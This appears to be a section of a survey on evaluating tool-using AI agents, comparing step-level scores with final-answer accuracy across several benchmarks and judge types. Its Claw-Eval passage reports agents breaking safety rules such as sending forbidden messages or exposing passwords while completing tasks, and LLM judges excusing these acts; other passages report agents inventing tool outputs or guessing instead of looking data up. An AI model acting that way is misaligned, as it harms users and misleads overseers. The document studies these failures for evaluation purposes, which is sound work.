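One BFCL example shows why these cases can be difficult. The user wants to copy some files, and the wrong action calls the copy tool with full file paths. The call looks sensible, but the tool accepts only names in the current folder, so the agent has to change folders first. A program that runs the call would catch the mistake immediately.

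### Choosing and checking a judge

The three kinds of judge differ in what they cost and which errors they catch.

| Judge | Cost | Coverage | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic checker | Cheap to run, but someone has to build it for each environment | Invalid calls and differences from a reference | Passes valid calls with the wrong values, or fails good alternatives to the reference |
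| Human experts | Expensive, especially for long runs | Any error they have the knowledge to recognize | Choose different steps as the first error |
| Language model | Several model calls per run | Any error that the instructions describe | Passes subtle errors, cites the wrong step, invents rules |

Deterministic checkers, such as the one for executability, always give the same result for the same input, but they miss many of the most common errors. In Sun and colleagues' tests of next-step planning, faulty logic was the most common type of error for all 12 models. Invented tools or data, which a program can often detect, appeared in less than 3% of cases.

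A language model can catch some logic errors with a moderate amount of computation. The system that the clinicians reviewed needed about 5 model calls and 22,000 tokens per run when it compared each step with one medical guideline, and 14 calls and 78,000 tokens with three. But model judges can misread tool output. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) reports that judges sometimes flagged an agent for inventing facts when it had only reported a tool failure. Agent Seer's judge, which assesses parameter values in context, could make similar mistakes.

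Using several judges can reduce false alarms. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a step counts as wrong only if all three human annotators mark it and cite evidence. Suppose each of three judges wrongly fails 2% of correct steps and catches 90% of errors, and their mistakes are independent. Requiring all three to agree almost eliminates false alarms but catches only 73% of errors. Requiring at least two to agree reduces false alarms to about 0.1% and catches 97% of errors. Real judges tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are versions of the same model, so the actual gains will be smaller.

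A scorer can measure a judge's false-alarm rate $f$ by running it on trajectories that people have confirmed are correct, and its miss rate $s$ by inserting known errors. If the judge passes a share $q$ of the steps it reaches before its first failure, including the failed step in the total, the agent's true step accuracy is approximately

$$p=\frac{q-s}{1-f-s}.$$

For example, if $f=0.02$, $s=0.30$ and $q=0.912$, then $p=0.90$. This calculation corrects the average if the error rates are about the same at every step, but it can't identify which runs the judge got wrong.

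To correct individual runs, a person can review the first step that the judge fails. If the failure is a false alarm, the judge continues to the next step. For a perfect agent and a judge with a 2% false-alarm rate, this takes an average of 0.4 reviews per twenty-step run and raises the expected prefix score from 0.81 to 1, provided the reviewer makes no mistakes. Finding errors the judge missed takes longer because the person has to read the steps it passed.

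## What step scores show that final answers hide

Even an accurate step score is worth the effort only if it reveals something that the final answer doesn't. The Earth-Agent benchmark lets us check this because Feng and colleagues scored both the steps and the answers of 13 models. Of its 248 questions, 100 are about raw satellite measurements, 88 about processed data such as temperature maps, and 60 about ordinary aerial photographs. Experts wrote and ran scripts to produce the reference trajectories.

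The table gives percentages for six of the models when they planned their own steps. Tool-Exact-Match and Parameter Accuracy are both prefix scores.

| Model | Final answer | Tools-Any-Order | Tools-In-Order | Tool-Exact-Match | Parameter Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.0 | 68.7 | 57.7 | 45.0 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 51.4 | 78.3 | 62.7 | 48.5 | 30.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 50.6 | 71.0 | 57.6 | 42.1 | 25.9 |
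| LLaMA-4 | 44.9 | 16.5 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 43.7 | 65.7 | 50.8 | 46.3 | 26.6 |
| Mistral Large | 30.0 | 27.7 | 11.8 | 9.1 | 7.2 |

GPT-5's score of 68.7 for tools in any order means it never used almost a third of the reference tools. It may have left out necessary work or used other tools for the same purpose. For example, the toolkit has at least six tools for estimating land temperature.

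The drop to 57.7 reflects both calls in the wrong order and repeated calls that the agent didn't make. If the scorer applies the formula literally, a single missing tool early in the task can also cause most of the loss.

The next drop, to 45.0, comes from extra calls between the reference calls. GPT-5 made 2.4 times as many calls as the references contain, and the score can't show whether the extra ones did any harm.

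The last drop, to 26.1, comes from calls to the right tool with different parameters. Some were real mistakes, but others may have been harmless, such as a new name for an output file. The score also excludes correct calls after the first mismatch, so GPT-5 may have gotten the parameters right in more than 26.1% of its calls.

DeepSeek-V3.1 beat GPT-5 on all four step measures, but its final-answer accuracy was 15 percentage points lower. Across all 13 models, the correlation between Parameter Accuracy and final-answer accuracy is about 0.70. Among the seven models with a Parameter Accuracy above 15%, it is about zero. Seven models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the step scores seem to separate models that can use the tools from models that can't, without predicting which of the capable ones will answer best.

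GPT-5's results for the three types of data are even stranger.

| Type of data | Final answer | Tools-In-Order | Parameter Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processed data | 75.0% | 38.4% | 17.6% |
| Raw measurements | 61.0% | 65.8% | 21.7% |
| Photographs | 59.3% | 75.0% | 46.2% |

GPT-5 was most accurate on the questions where it followed the references least. Feng and colleagues suggest that questions about processed data mostly need general reasoning and statistics, which language models are good at. Those questions probably also allow more ways to reach the answer. On photographs, the agent depends on other AI models to detect or classify objects, and those models make mistakes, so an agent can call the same tools as the experts and still get the wrong answer.

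### Guesses, other routes and strict matching

The averages give a minimum for how often a right answer came from a run that didn't fully match its reference. GPT-5 answered 66.0% of the questions correctly, and its average Parameter Accuracy was 26.1%. A run that matches completely scores 1, so at most 26.1% of its runs matched completely. Therefore at least $66.0-26.1=39.9\%$ of the questions had a right answer and an imperfect match, which is at least 60% of GPT-5's right answers. The same calculation gives a minimum of 97% for LLaMA-4.

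Guessing probably explains most of LLaMA-4's right answers. On processed data, it made only about a sixth as many tool calls as the references but still answered 60% of the questions correctly, compared with 50% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Feng and colleagues also tested models without tools, giving them only the question and the name of the data folder, and accuracy was about 37%. That is too high for blind guesses at exact quantities, so many of the questions presumably narrow the possible answers.

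Feng and colleagues conclude from this test that models can't answer the whole benchmark from memory. That's true, but a baseline of 37% also makes the accuracy figures much less impressive. If a model solves a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest correctly at rate $g$, its accuracy is $a=k+(1-k)g$, and so

$$k=\frac{a-g}{1-g}.$$

With $g=0.37$, this gives 46% for GPT-5, 23% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 13% for LLaMA-4 and 11% for GPT-4o. These are rough estimates, because models may guess less accurately on questions they can't solve. But if GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are equally good at guessing, guesses can't explain GPT-5's lead.

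An agent with tools may also behave differently from a model without them. GPT-5 made no tool calls on 25 questions and got only two of them right. Feng and colleagues attribute such failures to errors early in the run, so the agent probably failed before it could use its tools, rather than choosing to guess.

GPT-5 more likely reached its right answers through valid alternative routes and recovery from errors. When the researchers counted the errors of four models, GPT-5 made the most, even though it was the most accurate. Most of its errors were invalid parameters, and it never tried to call a tool that didn't exist. An agent can often fix an invalid parameter on the next call, but the failed call still ends the matching prefix. For the other three models, Kimi-K2, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.1, nearly 60% of errors were calls to tools or files that didn't exist, or repeated calls after the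 model should have stopped.

Strict matching lowers every model's step scores, and the published averages can't show by how much. To find out, someone would have to check whether each departure from the reference was a mistake in the runs that gave right answers.

### Better steps without better answers

Feng and colleagues also tested the models on a second version of every question, which described how to solve it. Across the 13 models and four step measures, 51 of the 52 scores went up. The average Tool-Exact-Match score rose from 25.1% to 32.4%. Final-answer accuracy rose for seven models, fell for five and stayed the same for one, and the average hardly changed, from 43.4% to 43.3%. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 66.0% to 62.4%.

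The instructions described the experts' approach, so they made the agents' tool calls more like the experts'. An agent that had already found another good method would gain step credit by switching, without answering any more questions correctly. An agent that failed because it misread the results would still misread them.

Feng and colleagues published these results in 2025, and newer work shows the same gap. *SkillEarth* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extracts written instructions, called skills, from demonstrated sequences of tool calls and gives the most relevant one to a language model. The paper compares this method with other agents for satellite data on the same 248 questions, using the small model Qwen3-4B. The table shows results without the added guidance.

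| Agent | Tools-In-Order | Tool-Exact-Match | Parameter Accuracy | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillEarth | 43.2% | 35.4% | 22.5% | 23.0% |
| HiRS-Agent | 41.1% | 31.7% | 19.5% | 44.0% |
| OpenEarthAgent | 39.0% | 28.6% | 19.0% | 18.2% |
| RS-Agent | 15.8% | 15.2% | 8.9% | 29.4% |

SkillEarth had the best step scores, but HiRS-Agent answered almost twice as many questions correctly. HiRS-Agent had the advantage of extra training and built-in expert knowledge. RS-Agent, which had expert knowledge but no extra training, also answered more questions correctly than SkillEarth, though its step scores were less than half as high.

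With the added guidance, SkillEarth's small model had a Parameter Accuracy of 28.2%, compared with 25.9% for GPT-5 in the original experiments. But it answered only 26.6% of the questions correctly, while GPT-5 answered 62.4%, so choosing between them on step scores alone would mean picking the worse agent.

Tang and colleagues also tested recent, larger models on OpenEarth-Bench, a different set of 1,169 tasks. In its step-by-step test, GPT-5.6 Terra and Qwen2.5-7B both got about 79% of parameter names and 38% of parameter values right. But when they had to complete whole tasks, GPT-5.6 Terra answered 50.8% correctly and Qwen2.5-7B answered 14.5%.

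Still, adding skills raised both the parameter-value score and the final-answer accuracy of all seven models in this experiment. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the gains were 5.1 and 3.1 percentage points. Step scores may therefore be more useful for comparing two versions of an agent that runs on the same model than for comparing different models.

### Choosing the wrong tool

The main reason to score steps is to find out what to fix. *TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) does this for the choice of tools and parameters. It has 5,670 requests and 1,228 working tools in ten areas, such as travel, finance and music. Some tasks need several independent calls, while others need a chain in which each call uses the previous call's result.

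The exact-match score is the share of tasks in which the agent called exactly the reference tools, regardless of the parameters it used. Inclusion is the share of reference tools that the agent called, and a third score checks the parameters. A language model judges the final answers.

For tasks with independent calls, the researchers worded each request in two ways. The direct version states what the user needs, such as hotels sorted by review score, while the indirect version only implies it, for instance by asking for hotels with a good record.

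| Model and wording | Exact match | Inclusion | Parameters | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4, direct | 84.6% | 85.5% | 83.9% | 90.5% |
| Claude 4, indirect | 44.5% | 66.8% | 79.4% | 51.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, direct | 81.7% | 82.5% | 81.9% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, indirect | 15.5% | 58.9% | 62.6% | 38.0% |

The final answers show that indirect requests are harder, but only the step scores show that Claude 4's difficulty was mostly with choosing tools, since its parameter score fell by less than five percentage points. That score is higher than the share of reference tools that Claude 4 called, so it can't cover every reference tool and presumably measures only the ones the model chose correctly.

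Models commonly failed in four ways. They confused similar tools, such as the search functions of Spotify and YouTube Music. They chose tools by their descriptions without checking which parameters the tools needed. They made redundant calls, for example by fetching every airport code in the world for a question about Zurich. When a request was indirect, they sometimes misunderstood the user and chose irrelevant tools. Any of these failures could make the final answer wrong, but each needs a different fix. Clearer tool descriptions, for example, might help a model tell two search tools apart but won't help it if it has misunderstood the user.

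Step scores can also locate a failure outside the model. When there are thousands of tools, developers often use a search program to pick a few for the model to choose from, and even a better model couldn't call a tool missing from that list. For indirect requests, one such program found only 58.5% of the necessary tools, even when its search was limited to the right area. Claude 4's exact-match score fell from 44.5% to 3.1%.

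Even then, the judge accepted 26.4% of Claude 4's final answers, so at least 23% of all tasks had an accepted answer without the exact set of tools. He and colleagues had removed most duplicate tools, so equivalent routes are a less likely explanation here than on the Earth-Agent benchmark. But the model may have answered from memory or made harmless extra calls, or the judge may have accepted answers it should have rejected.

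Exact-match scores fell as tasks required more tools, most steeply between three and five. He et al. interpret this as a bottleneck in moving from short to medium-length tasks. But an all-or-nothing score would fall this way even if the agent had the same success rate on every tool. At 90% per tool, with independent errors, the score is 73% for three tools, 59% for five and 48% for seven, so the steepest drop comes first. A sudden collapse at higher tool counts is better evidence of a specific problem with length. He et al. found such a collapse in o4-mini and Kimi-K2 on tasks with more than seven tools.

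### Skipped tools and ignored results

An agent can also fail before it makes any call or after it has made all the right ones. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) separates these failures with 750 tasks that require a tool and 250 control tasks that don't. The tasks cover finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and property.

When a task needs a tool, the tool returns a made-up value that differs from the one a model would probably remember, so the answer shows whether the model used the result. A fixed set of rules and two language models each label every run, and the majority label is used. A run is labeled a skipped tool if the model made no valid call, an ignored result if it made the call but didn't use the data, and an invented output if it added details the tool hadn't returned.

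| Model | Correct use | Skipped tool | Ignored result | Invented output | Unneeded calls on control tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3% | 28.5% | 5.1% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

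Skipping the tool was the most common failure for 18 of the 19 models. In ordinary use, final answers would often hide this, because a model that skips the lookup can still answer correctly if the value it memorized hasn't changed.

Step scores can miss cases where a model calls a tool but ignores the result. Qwen2.5-7B used the tool correctly in more tasks than Llama-3.1-8B, because Llama ignored the result far more often. A scorer that checked only whether the model called the tool would still rank Llama first, since it made a valid call in 79% of the tasks that needed one, compared with 71% for Qwen.

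How often models ignore the result also depends on the subject. Soni found that the median model ignored it in 12.2% of finance tasks and 0.7% of cybersecurity tasks, using only the rule-based labels and leaving out the two Llama models. The finance tasks use figures such as share prices, for which models may be able to produce a plausible number without the result.

The control tasks show how much the definition of accuracy can affect a comparison between models. A control task counts as a failure if the model makes any tool call, even if its answer is right. Llama-3.1-70B has an accuracy of 8.9% on these tasks, and Qwen2.5-72B, a model of about the same size, has 98.0%. The gap shows that Llama makes many unnecessary calls, which take time and cost money, but we can infer little from it about how often Llama's answers were wrong.

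*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) interfered with the tool's description, the user's request, the tool's output and the software environment. Across seven models and 15,456 test cases, the most damage came from interference with the output, which the model receives after the call.

### How closely steps and answers agree

*ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) measured the relationship between steps and answers more directly, using 485 questions that require several linked tool calls. People checked every step a language model proposed, corrected any that were wrong, and let the model continue from the corrected step. This produced 1,731 step labels and a verified answer to every question.

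Across 16 models, all released in 2024 or earlier, step scores and final-answer accuracy had a correlation of 0.63, so the step scores accounted for about 40% of the variation in accuracy. Mistral Large 2 had a higher step score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (72.7% versus 66.5%) but answered fewer questions correctly (46.3% versus 58.0%).

However, the researchers obtained this step score by showing each model a wrong step by another model next to the human correction and asking which was better. The score therefore measures how well a model recognizes a good step, not how well it produces one. Part of the gap between the two scores may come from that difference.

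In a second experiment in the same work, Nath and colleagues trained a model to score individual steps, then used it to choose the best of 30 attempts at each question. They tried four ways of combining an attempt's step scores into a single number.

| Attempt's score | Chosen answer was correct |
|---|---|
| Highest step score | 60.3% |
| Average step score | 25.7% |
| Lowest step score | 23.7% |
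| Product of the step scores | 23.1% |

The lowest step score and the product of the step scores penalize an attempt heavily for one bad step, as a first-error rule does. The researchers found that the lowest score and the average penalized attempts in which the agent made a mistake, recovered and reached the right answer. The product also favoured short attempts, because multiplying more probabilities gives a smaller number.

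This is good evidence against using such rules to predict whether an answer is right, but it doesn't show that the highest step score is a good measure of the steps. The highest-scoring step tended to come late in the attempt, when the model being scored already had most of the tool results. The winning method may therefore work largely as a check on the answer.

### Successes that shouldn't count

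The opposite problem occurs when an agent reaches a good result in an unacceptable way. Tang and colleagues give a harmless example, in which several agents had to find the smallest aeroplane in a photograph. SkillEarth calculated the areas of all six candidates and chose the smallest. Earth-Agent also found the right aeroplane, but its tool calls were wrong, so it would probably fail on many similar photographs.

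Other violations do harm even when the task succeeds. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, built safety rules into ordinary office tasks, for example by forbidding the agent to send certain messages or expose passwords. They also made tools fail on purpose to test whether the agent recovered. An agent's score is

$$\text{safety}\times(0.8\times\text{completion}+0.2\times\text{recovery}),$$

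so an agent that gets zero for safety gets zero overall, however well it did the task.

The scorer uses three records of each agent run: the calls and their results, the logs of the services that received the calls, and a copy of the files and other data at the end of the run. Fixed rules check precise conditions, such as whether the agent made a forbidden call, and a language model judges the rest.

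Ye and colleagues compared this system with a single language model judge on more than 2,000 runs. The judge missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the full system had found (44%) and 15 of the 118 failures to recover (13%). With only 27 violations, the 44% is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 63%. The full system seems to have been right about most of the disputed cases. Two people who didn't know which system had flagged each case agreed with the full system in all 12 safety cases and 13 of the 15 recovery cases.

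The simple judge received every tool call and even the source code of the scoring rules. It lacked only the service logs and the final data, so the researchers' name for it, "trajectory-opaque", is misleading. The researchers report that it couldn't apply exact rules reliably and sometimes excused the agent's actions. Showing a language model all the steps is therefore not enough to catch forbidden actions, and a program should check any rule that is precise enough to code.

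Repeating a task can expose some lucky successes without any step scores. Qwen 3.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 71.9% of the office and dialogue tasks, and in all three on 56.8%. For DeepSeek V3.2, the figures were 69.3% and 40.2%. But repetition doesn't catch an agent that breaks the same rule every time, or one that always answers correctly from memory instead of looking the answer up.

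### Four combinations of steps and answers

These findings fall into four cases, depending on whether the answer was right and whether the steps were sound. Steps count as sound if they made sense and broke no rules, even when they differed from the reference.

| Answer | Steps | Examples | Final-answer check | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Sound | Run B, or a different but valid way to calculate a temperature | Passes | Passes, unless the scorer insists on one route |
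| Right | Unsound | Guesses, skipped lookups, broken safety rules | Passes | Can detect the problem, if it tests for the right thing |
| Wrong | Sound | A correct call followed by an ignored result, or a tool that returns a wrong value | Fails | Passes |
| Wrong | Unsound | A wrong tool or a wrong parameter value | Fails | Fails, and can show where the run first went wrong |

A final-answer check is better than step scores at detecting a wrong answer after sound steps. GPT-5.5's failures on VAKRA after correct calls showed that this case isn't rare. A developer who looked only at the model's step scores would miss those failures. Looking only at its answers would reveal them, but the developer might then waste time trying to improve its tool calls.

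When an agent reaches the right answer through unsound steps, detecting the fault requires a step score suited to that type of fault. Comparing the agent's calls with a reference can reveal a skipped lookup, but it may also flag a valid shortcut. It may miss a forbidden message sent after the last reference call, because the agent already has full marks on a prefix score by then, so catching that message requires a separate rule.

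Separate averages don't show exactly how common each case is. With indirect requests in TRAJECT-Bench, GPT-5 mini gave the right answer in 38.0% of tasks and called exactly the reference tools in 15.5%. If we use an exact match as a proxy for sound steps, these figures allow the following ranges.

| | Exact match | No exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0 to 15.5% | 22.5 to 38.0% |
| Wrong answer | 0 to 15.5% | 46.5 to 62.0% |

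If every run with the right tools also gave the right answer, that would suggest that better tool choice is the way to improve the agent. If none of them did, and every right answer came from a run with missing or extra tools, that would suggest something is badly wrong with the test or with how the agent uses tool results. A benchmark that scores both steps and answers can show where an agent falls between these extremes by counting the runs with each combination of right or wrong tools and right or wrong answers.
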